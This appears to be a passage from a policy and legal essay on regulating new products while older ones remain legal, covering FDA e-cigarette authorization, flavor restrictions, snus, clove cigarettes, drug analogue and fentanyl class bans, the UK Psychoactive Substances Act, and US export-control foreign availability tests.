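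A newer product can reach the market if the FDA finds it *substantially equivalent* to an older one, called the *predicate*. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the new product must have the same characteristics as the predicate, or differences that do not raise different questions of public health. The manufacturer files a report comparing the two, and the FDA's *Content and Format of Substantial Equivalence Reports* (2021) sets out what the report must contain. For products introduced between the cut-off date and March 22, 2011, Congress let companies that filed a report by that date keep selling the product unless the FDA ruled against it.

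Any other new product needs a marketing order. To get one, the manufacturer must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains that the FDA has to consider the whole population, including smokers who might quit and people who might start using nicotine.

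Substantial equivalence is thus a marginal-risk test with an old cigarette as the baseline. A new cigarette can pass it while being just as deadly as a cigarette from 2007. E-cigarettes only began to appear in the United States in the mid-2000s, so their makers had almost no predicates to point to and had to meet the public-health standard instead. A much less harmful product therefore faced the harder test. The FDA could not even up the treatment by banning cigarettes, because Congress kept that decision for itself. (British lawmakers made a similar choice when they exempted alcohol and nicotine from a general ban on new psychoactive substances.)

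The act did not cover e-cigarettes until the FDA extended it to them in August 2016. The agency let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were eventually due by September 9, 2020. By that date it had received applications for more than 6 million products.

### What a fruit flavor has to beat

The FDA accepted that e-cigarettes could help smokers switch to something less harmful. It worried mainly about sweet flavors, which appeal to teenagers. It therefore wanted evidence that sweet-flavored e-cigarettes helped adult smokers switch or cut down more than tobacco-flavored ones did, by enough to outweigh the risk to young people. Courts call this the *comparative-efficacy* standard.

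That comparison uses another e-cigarette as the baseline instead of a cigarette, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking does 20 units of harm to a person and vaping does 1. A fruit-flavored e-cigarette gets 100 smokers to switch, and 500 teenagers who would otherwise have used no nicotine start using it. If tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes are already on sale, 80 of those smokers would have switched without it.

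| Baseline | Extra smokers who switch | Harm avoided | Harm to teenagers | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cigarettes on sale | 100 | 1,900 | 500 | 1,400 units less harm |
| Tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes also on sale | 20 | 380 | 500 | 120 units more harm |

With the second baseline, the fruit flavor reduces harm only if at least 27 of the 100 smokers would not have switched without it. The FDA's choice of baseline is reasonable, since tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes are on sale. But the decision then depends on how many smokers find the tobacco flavor good enough, and few small companies can afford a study to measure this.

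In September 2021, the FDA denied applications from two makers of bottled, flavored e-cigarette liquid, and they challenged the denials. The Fifth Circuit sided with them, concluding that the FDA had told applicants one thing and then done another, which it called a "surprise switcheroo" (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, decided on April 2, 2025. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the denials were sufficiently consistent with the FDA's earlier guidance on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavors, and types of device.

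The FDA had also declined to read the companies' plans for keeping their products away from minors. It no longer disputed that this was an error, and the justices sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the error mattered. They did not decide whether the FDA should have adopted its standard through a formal rule with public comment.

The Fifth Circuit decided that question against the agency on August 19 in *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026). Judge Jerry Smith, who had written the asbestos opinion nearly 35 years earlier, held that the standard was in effect a rule. The companies showed that the FDA had denied more than 1.2 million flavored products, which the court considered a "de facto ban". That same month, the Ninth Circuit found that the FDA had properly adopted and applied the standard, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored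 Products* (2026). The conflict leaves it uncertain whether the standard is lawful, although neither court held that comparing flavors is irrational.

### Authorizations since the Supreme Court ruling

By January 2025 the FDA had authorized 34 e-cigarettes, 30 tobacco-flavored and 4 menthol. By May 2026 the total was 45. The newest were four products from Glas, including the first in flavors other than tobacco or menthol. Users must verify their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone, and the device stops working when it is away from the phone. In *FDA Expands Market Access, Authorizes New ENDS Products* (2026), the agency describes effective age checks of this kind as an additional way for a flavored product to meet the standard for authorization.

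Glas would apparently have failed under the older approach. An FDA memo found that smokers who tried its e-cigarettes were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but its mango and blueberry flavors had no statistically significant advantage over a tobacco flavor (Perrone 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). FDA reviewers said Glas did not have to show an added benefit for adults because young people were unlikely to use the product. The lock is meant to bring the table's 500 teenagers close to zero, so that even a small benefit to smokers is enough. This reasoning seems sound if the lock works outside the company's own studies. In late August the FDA also authorized a Juul device with age verification, in tobacco and menthol (CBS News 2026, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*).

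Nicotine pouches have won authorization more easily. *FDA Recognizes Nicotine Harm Reduction as Brussels Questions Science* (Robert, 2026), an article on a website about pouches, counts 67 authorized products after the FDA approved 24 more on October 30. *FDA authorizes 20 ZYN nicotine pouches* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in July the agency let the maker of ZYN, a leading brand, market 20 of its pouches with a claim of reduced risk.

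Companies had been selling many e-cigarettes without FDA authorization. On May 8, 2026, the FDA issued a policy on which of these products it would take enforcement action against first. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the policy could allow more unauthorized products to be sold and that it surprised senior officials in the agency's tobacco center. Health groups sued in July, and their complaint, *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA* (2026), calls the policy an unlawful way to avoid the review that Congress required.

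Around the start of October, the maker of a flavored liquid called Naked 100 asked to join the case to defend the policy, telling the court that a reversal could force its products off the market (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*). Its argument resembles the reliance argument for old power plants, except that its products never had permission. The company's request also supports Wansley's warning that a product becomes harder to regulate once an industry has grown up around it.

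### Cigarette sales after flavor limits

More than a quarter of Americans live in a state or locality that restricts sales of flavored e-cigarettes (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024, *Flavored e-cigarette sales restrictions and young adult tobacco use*). These places adopted their restrictions at different times, so economists can compare sales before and after.

The best-known estimate comes from *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2023), which matched retail sales data to flavor restrictions in 7 states and more than 375 localities. It found that stores sold 12 more cigarettes for every 0.7 milliliters of e-cigarette liquid they no longer sold. The published version (2026) uses sales from January 2018 through March 2023 and finds that the restrictions substantially reduced total e-cigarette sales.

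A Juul pod holds 0.7 milliliters, and Juul used to describe a pod as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes. By that rough measure, buyers replaced about 60% of the lost vaping with smoking, so *q* in the formula 1 − *qe* is about 0.6. The limits then increase the harm to these buyers if a pack is more than about 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.6) as harmful as a pod. The real ratio is probably much higher, because e-cigarettes contain far lower levels of toxins. If a pack is ten times as harmful, the formula gives 1 − 6 = −5, which means six times as much harm as before. This calculation is crude because it treats packages sold as if they were people and ignores anyone who would have started vaping later.

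Standard cigarettes made up 71% of the increase in smoking after the limits, according to Reason's *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking*, so a menthol ban would not have prevented most of it. Some critics had suspected that the limits raised smoking only because menthol cigarettes were still available to people who like flavors. The increase also appeared in brands that underage smokers disproportionately use.

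Canada offers a second test. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) estimates that flavor limits there raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. It uses a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in sales where a restriction took effect with the change over the same period where none did. In gas stations and convenience stores, sales of tobacco-flavored and unflavored vaping products rose by 123%. Many vapers therefore accepted the plainer products, as the FDA's standard assumes, but enough of them bought cigarettes to show up in the national sales figures.

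Not every study has found a lasting rise in cigarette sales after a flavor ban. *The Impact of New Jersey's 2020 E-cigarette Flavor Ban* found only a brief rise in cigarette and cigar sales right after the ban, and no significant overall trend in cigarette sales. The study is weak evidence either way because it covers one state in the first year of the pandemic. The larger studies are more convincing, although the same few economists wrote several of them. *Reason* reports that 16 of 18 studies of other e-cigarette restrictions, such as taxes and minimum ages, are consistent with the larger studies' findings.

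### Teenagers who would not have smoked

Health groups reply that a comparison with cigarettes leaves out the people they worry about most, teenagers who would never have smoked. If one of them takes up a fruit-flavored e-cigarette, the right comparison is with using no nicotine at all, so any harm from the product is extra harm. The FDA gave a similar reason for its denials, adding that people almost always begin using tobacco in adolescence.

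By 2015, high school students used e-cigarettes more than cigarettes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* gives estimates of how many middle and high school students had vaped in the past month: 3.58 million in 2020, 2.55 million in 2022 and 1.63 million in 2024. The American Medical Association, in *High court sends e-cigarette case back to 5th Circuit*, partly credits the FDA's denials with bringing teenage tobacco use to its lowest level in 25 years.

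The denials can explain only some of that decline, because many of the denied products stayed on sale. The FDA also acknowledged that after it concentrated on sweet flavors in cartridges, such as Juul's, in 2020, teenagers moved to disposable e-cigarettes in the same flavors.

Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that flavor limits reduce youth vaping. They compared survey answers from young people in places with and without such limits. The limits reduced frequent and daily vaping among youth by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, with similar effects at ages 18 to 20. But the study also found an unintended shift towards cigarettes. If this is right, some of the young vapers would otherwise have smoked.

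How to weigh the two effects depends on whether vaping leads the teenagers to smoke. In the invented example, 500 teenage vapers suffer 500 units of harm if they only vape. If vaping leads 50 of them to become smokers, the total rises to 450 + 1,000 = 1,450 units. Researchers have argued for years over whether vaping causes smoking or merely attracts teenagers who would have smoked anyway, and surveys can hardly settle the question.

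The sales studies suggest that flavor limits have probably harmed adults who smoke. The limits have also benefited teenagers, though the size of that benefit is less certain. Age-locked devices are attractive because they might avoid this trade-off. Health groups remain doubtful, and the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026) opposed the Glas decision. A health advocate quoted in CBS News' *As FDA approves new marketing for nicotine pouches, some doctors sound alarms* (2026) called pouches a "profound risk" for young people.

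### One step at a time

A company may also argue in court that restricting its product makes no sense while a similar or worse one stays on sale. That issue did not arise in *Wages*, because Congress had decided to spare cigarettes and the justices examined only how the FDA had treated its applicants. In other cases, courts have ruled differently on this argument, depending mainly on how good a reason they demand for the restriction.

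American constitutional law requires very little consistency in how legislatures treat similar businesses. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), opticians challenged an Oklahoma law that stopped them from fitting or replacing lenses without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. The law exempted shops selling ready-made glasses, which customers could buy without an examination. The opticians argued that the exemption violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

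The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. Justice William Douglas wrote that reform "may take one step at a time", starting with the part of a problem that seems most urgent to legislators. He suggested that ready-made glasses might be a small business in Oklahoma or raise different problems, but the state did not have to prove either. Under this test, now called *rational basis review*, a law on ordinary business survives if a legislator could have had a sensible reason for the distinction.

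The 2007 cut-off date would almost certainly pass the test, because Congress could have reasoned that tens of millions of people were already addicted to cigarettes and that keeping new products out was easier than removing existing ones. The test does not require Congress ever to take the next step, so an exemption can pass even if it turns out to be permanent.

### Snus and the meaning of "new"

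Snus is moist tobacco that users place under the lip. The European Union banned it in 1992. Sweden, where snus is popular, won an exemption when it joined in 1995. Cigarettes and chewing tobacco stayed legal throughout the EU. The manufacturer Swedish Match challenged the ban twice.

EU law requires legislators to treat comparable situations alike unless they have an objective justification for a difference. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that snus was not fundamentally different from chewing tobacco in composition or use. But it held that snus was in a different situation because it had been new to most of the market when the EU banned it, and it appealed to young people. The court also gave legislators wide discretion on health, and would overturn a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate.

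By 2018 there was more evidence that snus is less harmful than smoking, and e-cigarettes were legal, but Swedish Match lost again. The court reasoned that snus would still be novel if the EU allowed it, and so could attract young people. This is somewhat circular, since snus was still novel largely because the EU had kept it out for 26 years, and it would stay novel as long as the ban continued.

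The EU had meanwhile allowed companies to sell newer kinds of tobacco product under certain conditions. The judges accepted this too, because nobody had yet been able to study those products' effects, whereas scientists knew enough about the harms of snus. The judges thus treated newness as a reason to regulate snus more strictly than cigarettes, but also as a reason to regulate the other products less strictly than snus. Since 2019, the FDA has let Swedish Match advertise some of its snus in the United States as less risky than cigarettes.

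### Clove cigarettes and menthol

The Tobacco Control Act also banned cigarettes with flavors such as clove, fruit and candy, but allowed menthol. Clove cigarettes made up about 0.1% of the US market and came mostly from Indonesia. Menthol cigarettes made up about a quarter, and American factories produced nearly all of them. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid technical regulations that treat imports less favorably than similar domestic products.

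In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body applied a test with two main parts:

1. Are the products "like" each other, meaning that they compete closely enough for buyers? It found that clove and menthol cigarettes are, since both flavors mask the harshness of tobacco and appeal to young smokers.
2. Does the rule put imports at a disadvantage and, if so, does the disadvantage come only from a legitimate and even-handed distinction? The United States lost on this point.

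The American government had defended the menthol exemption by arguing that a ban might cause withdrawal in millions of menthol smokers, overwhelming health services, and that a black market might develop. The Appellate Body was unconvinced, because menthol smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes, which contain the same addictive nicotine. The availability of a substitute therefore weakened the case for exempting an older product, although critics usually cite it as a reason not to restrict a new one.

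The WTO objected to the United States banning clove cigarettes while allowing menthol ones, not to the clove ban itself. The United States could have complied by banning menthol too or by allowing clove. It did neither, and it settled with Indonesia in 2014 with the clove ban still in place. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

Under *Lee Optical*, the clove ban would have passed easily, because a legislature can rationally start with a flavor that few people smoke. Trade judges are rightly more suspicious, because an exemption for established products often protects the domestic companies that make them, and foreign producers have no vote in the legislature that grants it. The EU court's test falls between the two. The court requires an actual difference between the products but accepts newness and appeal to the young as differences.

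China makes most of the world's e-cigarettes, so the 2007 cut-off date might be harder to defend at the WTO than in an American court. But China would first have to show that e-cigarettes and cigarettes are "like products". The United States could answer that teenagers take up the two at different rates, and that it reviews American e-cigarettes the same way as Chinese ones.

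## Drug analogues and the reach of bans to similar substances

With cigarettes, power plants and guns, lawmakers restricted the new product while the old one stayed legal, but the reverse happens with recreational drugs. Cocaine and LSD are already illegal, but a chemist who slightly alters either molecule may get a drug that works similarly and is not on the list of banned substances. DuPont also replaced one compound with a close relative when it moved from PFOA to GenX, but drug makers often do this specifically to get around the law. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how closely a new substance must resemble a banned one before the ban covers it.

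### The Analogue Act

American law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and is meant for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Adding a drug to a schedule takes time, and in 1985 a Senate committee reported that the police were one step behind underground chemists. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the act, courts treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is an *analogue* of a listed one and is intended for human consumption.

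The definition of an analogue has three parts:

1. Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
2. Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug.
3. The person selling it claims or intends that it has such an effect.

An earlier House bill had the word "and" after the first part, but Congress left it out of the final version, so prosecutors could argue that any one of the three parts was enough. On that reading, concentrated caffeine would count as an analogue because of its effect, and powdered sugar would count if a dealer passed it off as cocaine. Most courts have therefore required a similar structure plus either a similar effect or a claim of one, although OpenJurist's *United States v. Roberts* lists a few that did not decide the question or described the test differently.

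The ban covers only analogues intended for human consumption, which protects ordinary chemical suppliers, whose catalogs include many compounds that resemble drugs. Drug sellers tried to use the same limit by labeling their products "not for human consumption", but the label gives them little protection because a jury can consider how they actually marketed the product.

### An old antidepressant in court

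The US District Court for the District of Colorado, in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), had to decide whether a drug called AET was an analogue. The drug company Upjohn had introduced AET as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrawn it some years later because of its toxic side effects, but two chemical manufacturers still sold it without restriction. Damon Forbes and the other defendants had allegedly bought it by mail from one of these manufacturers and distributed it. Prosecutors argued that it resembled DMT and DET, two hallucinogens in Schedule I.

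The government's own chemists disagreed. One from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified that all three drugs are similar because they belong to the tryptamine family. Another DEA chemist testified that AET is not similar to the other two because it is a primary amine and they are tertiary amines, meaning a key nitrogen atom is bonded to one carbon atom in AET and to three in the others. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to judge similarity. In 1990 the same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this disagreement.

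Judge Lewis Babcock dismissed the case. A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if it fails to give people fair warning or allows arbitrary enforcement, and he found that the definition did both when applied to AET. As far as he could see, only the prosecutors and their choice of chemist had changed between 1990 and 1992.

The ruling covered only AET, and later defendants have had little success with the same argument. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it in a case about the stimulant α-PVP, following its own 2018 decision. Forbes had an unusually good case, because AET began as a medicine and the government's experts openly disagreed. A dealer whose chemist has just modified a banned stimulant is much less likely to persuade a judge that he could not have expected the charge.

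### What a seller has to know

Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. The store paid $15 a gram and charged customers $30 to $70. Some of his labels said the product contained no listed drugs or analogues of them. The trial judge told jurors they could convict him if he had knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and had intended people to consume it. They found him guilty on all nine counts.

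In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the seller knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show that he knew the law controlled the product, even if he did not know what was in it. Or they can show that he knew which analogue he was selling, including the features that made it one, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The justices found the jury instruction inadequate and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the error had affected the verdict.

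Chief Justice John Roberts objected to part of the reasoning because he thought a seller might know what a drug was without knowing that it was controlled. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, which are both cough suppressants that some people take recreationally, though only hydrocodone is controlled.

Babcock complained in 1992 that a person could break the Analogue Act without knowing that the drug was similar to an illegal one. The justices largely addressed that complaint in *McFadden* by requiring knowledge, which they said makes a law less vague. This requirement helps less with a drug like AET, since a seller can hardly know that two molecules are substantially similar when the DEA's chemists can't agree on whether they are.

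Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs*, objects that the act still makes jurors settle questions of chemistry by choosing between rival experts. Chemists watch which analogues the government adds to the schedules, then make something slightly different.

### Four ways to define a ban

| The ban covers | Example | What prosecutors must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
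| Named substances | The US schedules before 1986 | The drug is on the list | A small change to the molecule escapes it |
| Similar substances, judged case by case | The Analogue Act | Similar structure, and a similar effect or a claim of one | Sellers and police may not know the answer before trial |
| A chemical family | US control of fentanyl-related substances | The molecule fits a written description | It can include harmless members and misses other families |
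| Anything with a certain effect | The UK Psychoactive Substances Act | The drug can affect the mind | It covers so much that it needs a list of exemptions |

A ban on named drugs is the clearest kind and the easiest to get around. A ban on a chemical family is nearly as clear, because a laboratory can compare a molecule with the description before anyone sells it. But structure is only a proxy for danger, much like computing power in AI laws that cover models based on how much their developers used. Similar molecules can have very different effects. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is almost identical in structure to oxymorphone, a powerful opioid.

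A ban that defines drugs by their effect on the mind is the hardest to design around, because recreational users want that effect. It is also clearer to sellers than it sounds, since anyone selling a powder to get people high knows it is meant to have an effect. Proving the effect in court takes more work, and British defendants have disputed it for both nitrous oxide and synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis.

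### Banning the fentanyl family

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, is in Schedule II because it has medical uses. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put its unlisted chemical relatives into Schedule I as a class. The agency based this on their chemical structure, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). China, a major source of illicit fentanyl, imposed its own class-wide control in May 2019. Congress extended the American control in February 2020 and several more times after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025). In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent.

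The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025, Public Law 119-26) defines fentanyl-related substances by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one particular ring of atoms with a similar ring. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but any substance that fits is illegal even if it is not listed. A jury therefore no longer has to decide whether such a drug is "substantially similar" to fentanyl.

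Supporters expected the class ban to deter people from inventing new variants, as the Department of Justice (2021) argued when it asked Congress to make the ban permanent. But at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), the subcommittee's chair noted that fentanyl-related deaths had kept rising under the temporary 2018 ban. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, concluded that the ban had reduced neither deaths nor trafficking.

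Death figures are a poor test of this ban because most of the trade was in fentanyl itself, which was illegal to traffic long before 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that the number of people sentenced in federal courts for trafficking fentanyl rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024, while the number sentenced for trafficking its analogues rose from 126 to 348. Analogues' share of the total therefore fell from about 12% to 9%, though sentencing figures also depend on which cases prosecutors choose to pursue. American overdose deaths fell by roughly a quarter in 2024 with the same temporary control in force, but it would be just as wrong to credit the ban with that drop.

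The ban could remove the legal advantage of a new variant. A trafficker who gives up on variants can go back to ordinary fentanyl, so *q* in the formula 1 − *qe* is probably close to 1. But some variants are far stronger than fentanyl, and keeping those off the market could still save lives. The ban may well have prevented some of them from appearing, but the statistics can't show how many were never made.

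### Harmless and useful relatives

The main objection to class-wide bans is that they cover compounds nobody has tested. Some fentanyl analogues may have no effect on people, and others might become medicines, perhaps including new treatments for overdoses. In 2020, Congress ordered a study of whether the fentanyl class included substances with a possible medical use or little potential for abuse.

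Defenders reply that the government can exempt harmless members later and let scientists study the rest in the meantime. The Biden administration's 2021 proposal included a faster way to move a substance out of Schedule I if it turned out to be less dangerous. The 2025 act does not, although a substance leaves the class if the government schedules it separately through the ordinary process.

Congress did make research on any Schedule I drug easier, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025). Scientists with certain federal approvals can start 30 days after notifying the Attorney General, and one registration can cover several sites, according to *HALT Fentanyl Act explained* (2025). Researchers who are already registered can continue their work when the government adds a new substance to Schedule I.

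This answers the objection about medicines better than the one about punishment. More than 100 civil rights groups opposed the class ban, partly because it brought more substances under mandatory minimum sentences. A person could in principle go to prison for selling a compound that does nothing, though few people seem to have been at risk of this so far. According to the Congressional Research Service, two people were sentenced for fentanyl-related substances in 2019 and one in 2020, with several more cases pending. With so few convictions, any large benefit from the ban has probably come from deterrence.

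### Britain's ban on anything psychoactive

By 2015 the British government had banned more than 500 new drugs, mostly products that shops and websites sold as "legal highs". Lord Bates, the minister who introduced a broader ban, called the process a game of "cat and mouse" (Hansard, *Psychoactive Substances Bill*, 2015). Europe's early warning system identified 24 new drugs in 2009 and 81 in 2013. Deaths linked to such drugs in England and Wales rose from 29 in 2011 to 60 in 2013.

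The Psychoactive Substances Act took effect on May 26, 2016. It covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Making, supplying or importing one for human consumption can bring up to seven years in prison, but possession for personal use is a crime only in prisons and other places of detention. The definition is so broad that one peer asked whether the minister would break the law by sending his wife fragrant flowers. (He said no, because nobody consumes flowers to get high.)

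Alcohol, nicotine and caffeine fit the definition of a psychoactive substance in the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, so Parliament exempted them by name. According to the Act's official notes, alcohol, tobacco, medicines and illegal drugs were exempted because other laws already controlled them, and caffeine and foods such as chocolate and nutmeg because their effect was negligible.

Brian Paddick, a Liberal Democrat peer, thought this was a bad way to make drug policy. In *Standing up for evidence-based policy on drug laws*, he points out that tea, beer and cigarettes would all have been illegal if ministers had not exempted them. The exemptions are hard to defend if the purpose was to prevent harm, since alcohol and tobacco kill far more people in Britain each year than legal highs ever did.

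The government's first reason explains well why this act did not need to cover alcohol. An American federal court accepted a similar reason in *NORML v. Bell* (1980). According to the case note archived by Erowid, a website about drugs, the court held that Congress could prefer other ways of regulating alcohol and tobacco. But other laws do not explain why a pub gets a license to sell a drug known to be harmful, while someone selling a milder new drug faces prison.

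Lord Bates replied that nobody had tested the new drugs, so nobody could tell which of them were safe. Ministers also doubted that they could define "low risk" well enough to license such products. New Zealand had offered licenses for low-risk drugs and had received no applications. The lack of testing is a reasonable argument for banning newly invented drugs, but it does not apply to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which dentists have used since the nineteenth century. The act banned supplying it for recreational use until November 2023, when the government made it a controlled drug instead.

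The British exemption covers caffeine in any form, but the reason for it applies only to products like a cup of tea, not to the pure powder. Babcock noted in the *Forbes* case that concentrated caffeine can be as stimulating as a controlled drug.

The charge of inconsistency is therefore mostly right if harm is the standard. The exemptions make more sense as a practical decision, because tens of millions of people used these products and a ban would have been unenforceable.

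Paddick proposed banning only substances that the government's scientific advisers considered harmful enough to be a social problem. The House of Lords rejected this by 314 votes to 95 (UK Parliament, 2015). Drug Science, a group of researchers critical of British drug policy, noted that the government's expert panel had wanted to exclude substances that cause little or no harm. Either change would have made the law less likely to ban harmless drugs, but the government would again have had to assess drugs one at a time, which it was trying to avoid.

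### What changed in Britain after 2016

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) concluded that the act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, read the review as an admission of failure. Its response, *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), stresses that the trade had moved from shops to street dealers. The review has evidence for both readings because the results differed greatly between groups of users.

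The clearest effect was on open sales. Within six months, police had counted 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and 31 that had shut down. By August 2017, 17 of the 104 British websites that sold them before the act had announced a move elsewhere in the EU, and only three of the others were still active. The act probably caused most of this, although Scottish and Northern Irish authorities had already closed nearly all of their shop trade under other laws.

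Use fell too. In England and Wales, 244,000 people aged 16 to 59 reported taking a new psychoactive drug in the year before the act, and 143,000 did in the following year. Nearly all of the fall was among people who also took other illegal drugs. The Home Office reasonably inferred that the new drugs had become harder to get or more expensive, since people who already broke drug laws were unlikely to stop because of one more law. Use did not fall among children aged 11 to 15 in England, and nitrous oxide use did not fall either.

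Use appears to have grown in prisons, where the act was strictest. The number of adults in treatment for these drugs in English prisons and other secure settings rose by a third, from 3,609 to 4,816.

In the act's first year, 32 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales reported a total of 989 seizures. The seizures show that the trade continued, but not whether it had shrunk, because there were no comparable figures from before the act.

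The figures for deaths point in opposite directions:

| Deaths involving the new drugs | England and Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 to April 2015 | 22 | 46 |
| May 2015 to April 2016 | 42 | 125 |
| May 2016 to April 2017 | 30 | 304 |

The act did not stop the rise in Scottish deaths, but there is little sign that it caused it. Deaths there grew by a factor of 2.7 in the year before the act and 2.4 in the year after. Most of the increase involved etizolam, a sedative, and the large majority of the people who died in Scotland had also taken another drug, such as heroin or methadone. The fall of 12 deaths in England and Wales is too small to prove anything, as the Home Office acknowledged.

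Calls to the National Poisons Information Service about the new drugs fell from 669 two years before the act to 464 the year before it and 143 the year after. Since calls were already falling, some of the decline after the act would probably have happened anyway.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody measured how many people switched to other drugs. Some homeless users and young people told researchers they had gone back to older illegal drugs. A study of patients with severe poisoning at 22 hospitals found new drugs less often and conventional ones more often after the act. The Home Office said it could not tell whether the act had reduced drug-related harm overall.

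The act did not stop new drugs from appearing either. British laboratories identified eight previously unseen drugs in 2015–16 and eight more in 2016–17. The Home Office suggested that this was because chemists still had foreign laws to evade and the act's penalties were lighter than those for controlled drugs. Because of the lighter penalties, the government kept moving dangerous substances onto the list of controlled drugs, including etizolam in June 2017. Its advisers had recommended a temporary order against etizolam the previous December, but the minister refused because the order would have made possession legal in prisons.

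### The arrival of nitazenes

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that drug companies developed in the 1950s but never brought to market. Some are stronger than fentanyl. Bans on the fentanyl family do not cover nitazenes because their chemical structure is different. They began to appear in street drugs in several countries in 2019, the year China's control of the whole fentanyl family took effect.

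The timing suggests that chemists were looking for an opioid outside the banned family. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Makers of illicit opioids also wanted a potent drug that they could produce without poppies and ship in small packages. Many nitazene users never chose to switch, because dealers had mixed the drug into heroin or fake pills without telling them.

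Britain's ban by effect covered nitazenes, a new family of opioids, so supplying them for people to take was illegal there from the start. They still spread and killed people. The government later added them to its list of controlled drugs, first by name and then, in January 2025, as a family. A gap in the law may help explain why chemists turned to nitazenes, but having no such gap did not keep them out of Britain.

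## Export controls on encryption, computers and AI model weights

American export law has a formal procedure for deciding when a control is pointless because comparable goods are available from sources it does not reach, a condition known as foreign availability. It is probably the closest thing in American law to an official test of the futility argument. Officials and companies have fought over this idea in disputes about encryption software, fast computers and, most recently, AI model weights.

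### What an exporter has to show

The consulting firm International Business-Government Counsellors traces the idea to the early Cold War, when American officials saw that U.S. controls on military goods would fail if other countries sold the same goods freely. In 1977, Congress exempted goods that were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and in comparable quality. The president could still control them if there was evidence that dropping the control would harm national security.

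The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, still in force in June 2026, contains the current test. It has four parts:

- **Available in fact.** The country can make the item itself or get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough to make the American control ineffective. For a "controlled country" such as China or Russia, this means enough to meet its military needs.
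- **Comparable quality.** The item is similar in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else that was a reason for the control.

In the formula 1 − *qe*, comparable quality means that *e* is close to 1, and the other three conditions allow *q* to be close to 1 too. The test is narrower than the futility argument because American rivals don't count. Of the rival models that Anthropic named in June 2026, only Kimi K2.7 might have counted.

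The procedure works as follows:

1. An exporter or another outside party submits evidence, such as foreign catalogs, sales receipts or a laboratory comparison. An official advisory committee can also start the process, as can the secretary of commerce.
2. The bureau decides whether the evidence justifies a full assessment. If so, it consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies.
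3. The secretary of commerce decides, within four months if the claim came from outside the government.
4. If the secretary finds foreign availability, the department removes the national security control or approves the disputed license, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse the license or the president overrides the finding.

A presidential override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to twelve more. During that time the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item to try to get them to stop. If the talks fail, the government must lift the control. This procedure gives the government up to eighteen months to reduce the supply of substitutes, which people who call a control futile usually take as given.

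An exporter who has been refused a license can argue that the buyer could get the same item elsewhere. The department will reject this argument if approving the sale would defeat the control, and it will not let a series of small approvals add up to the same result. This guards against something like baseline creep. When the department removes controls on an item, it must also remove them on similar items that are less capable.

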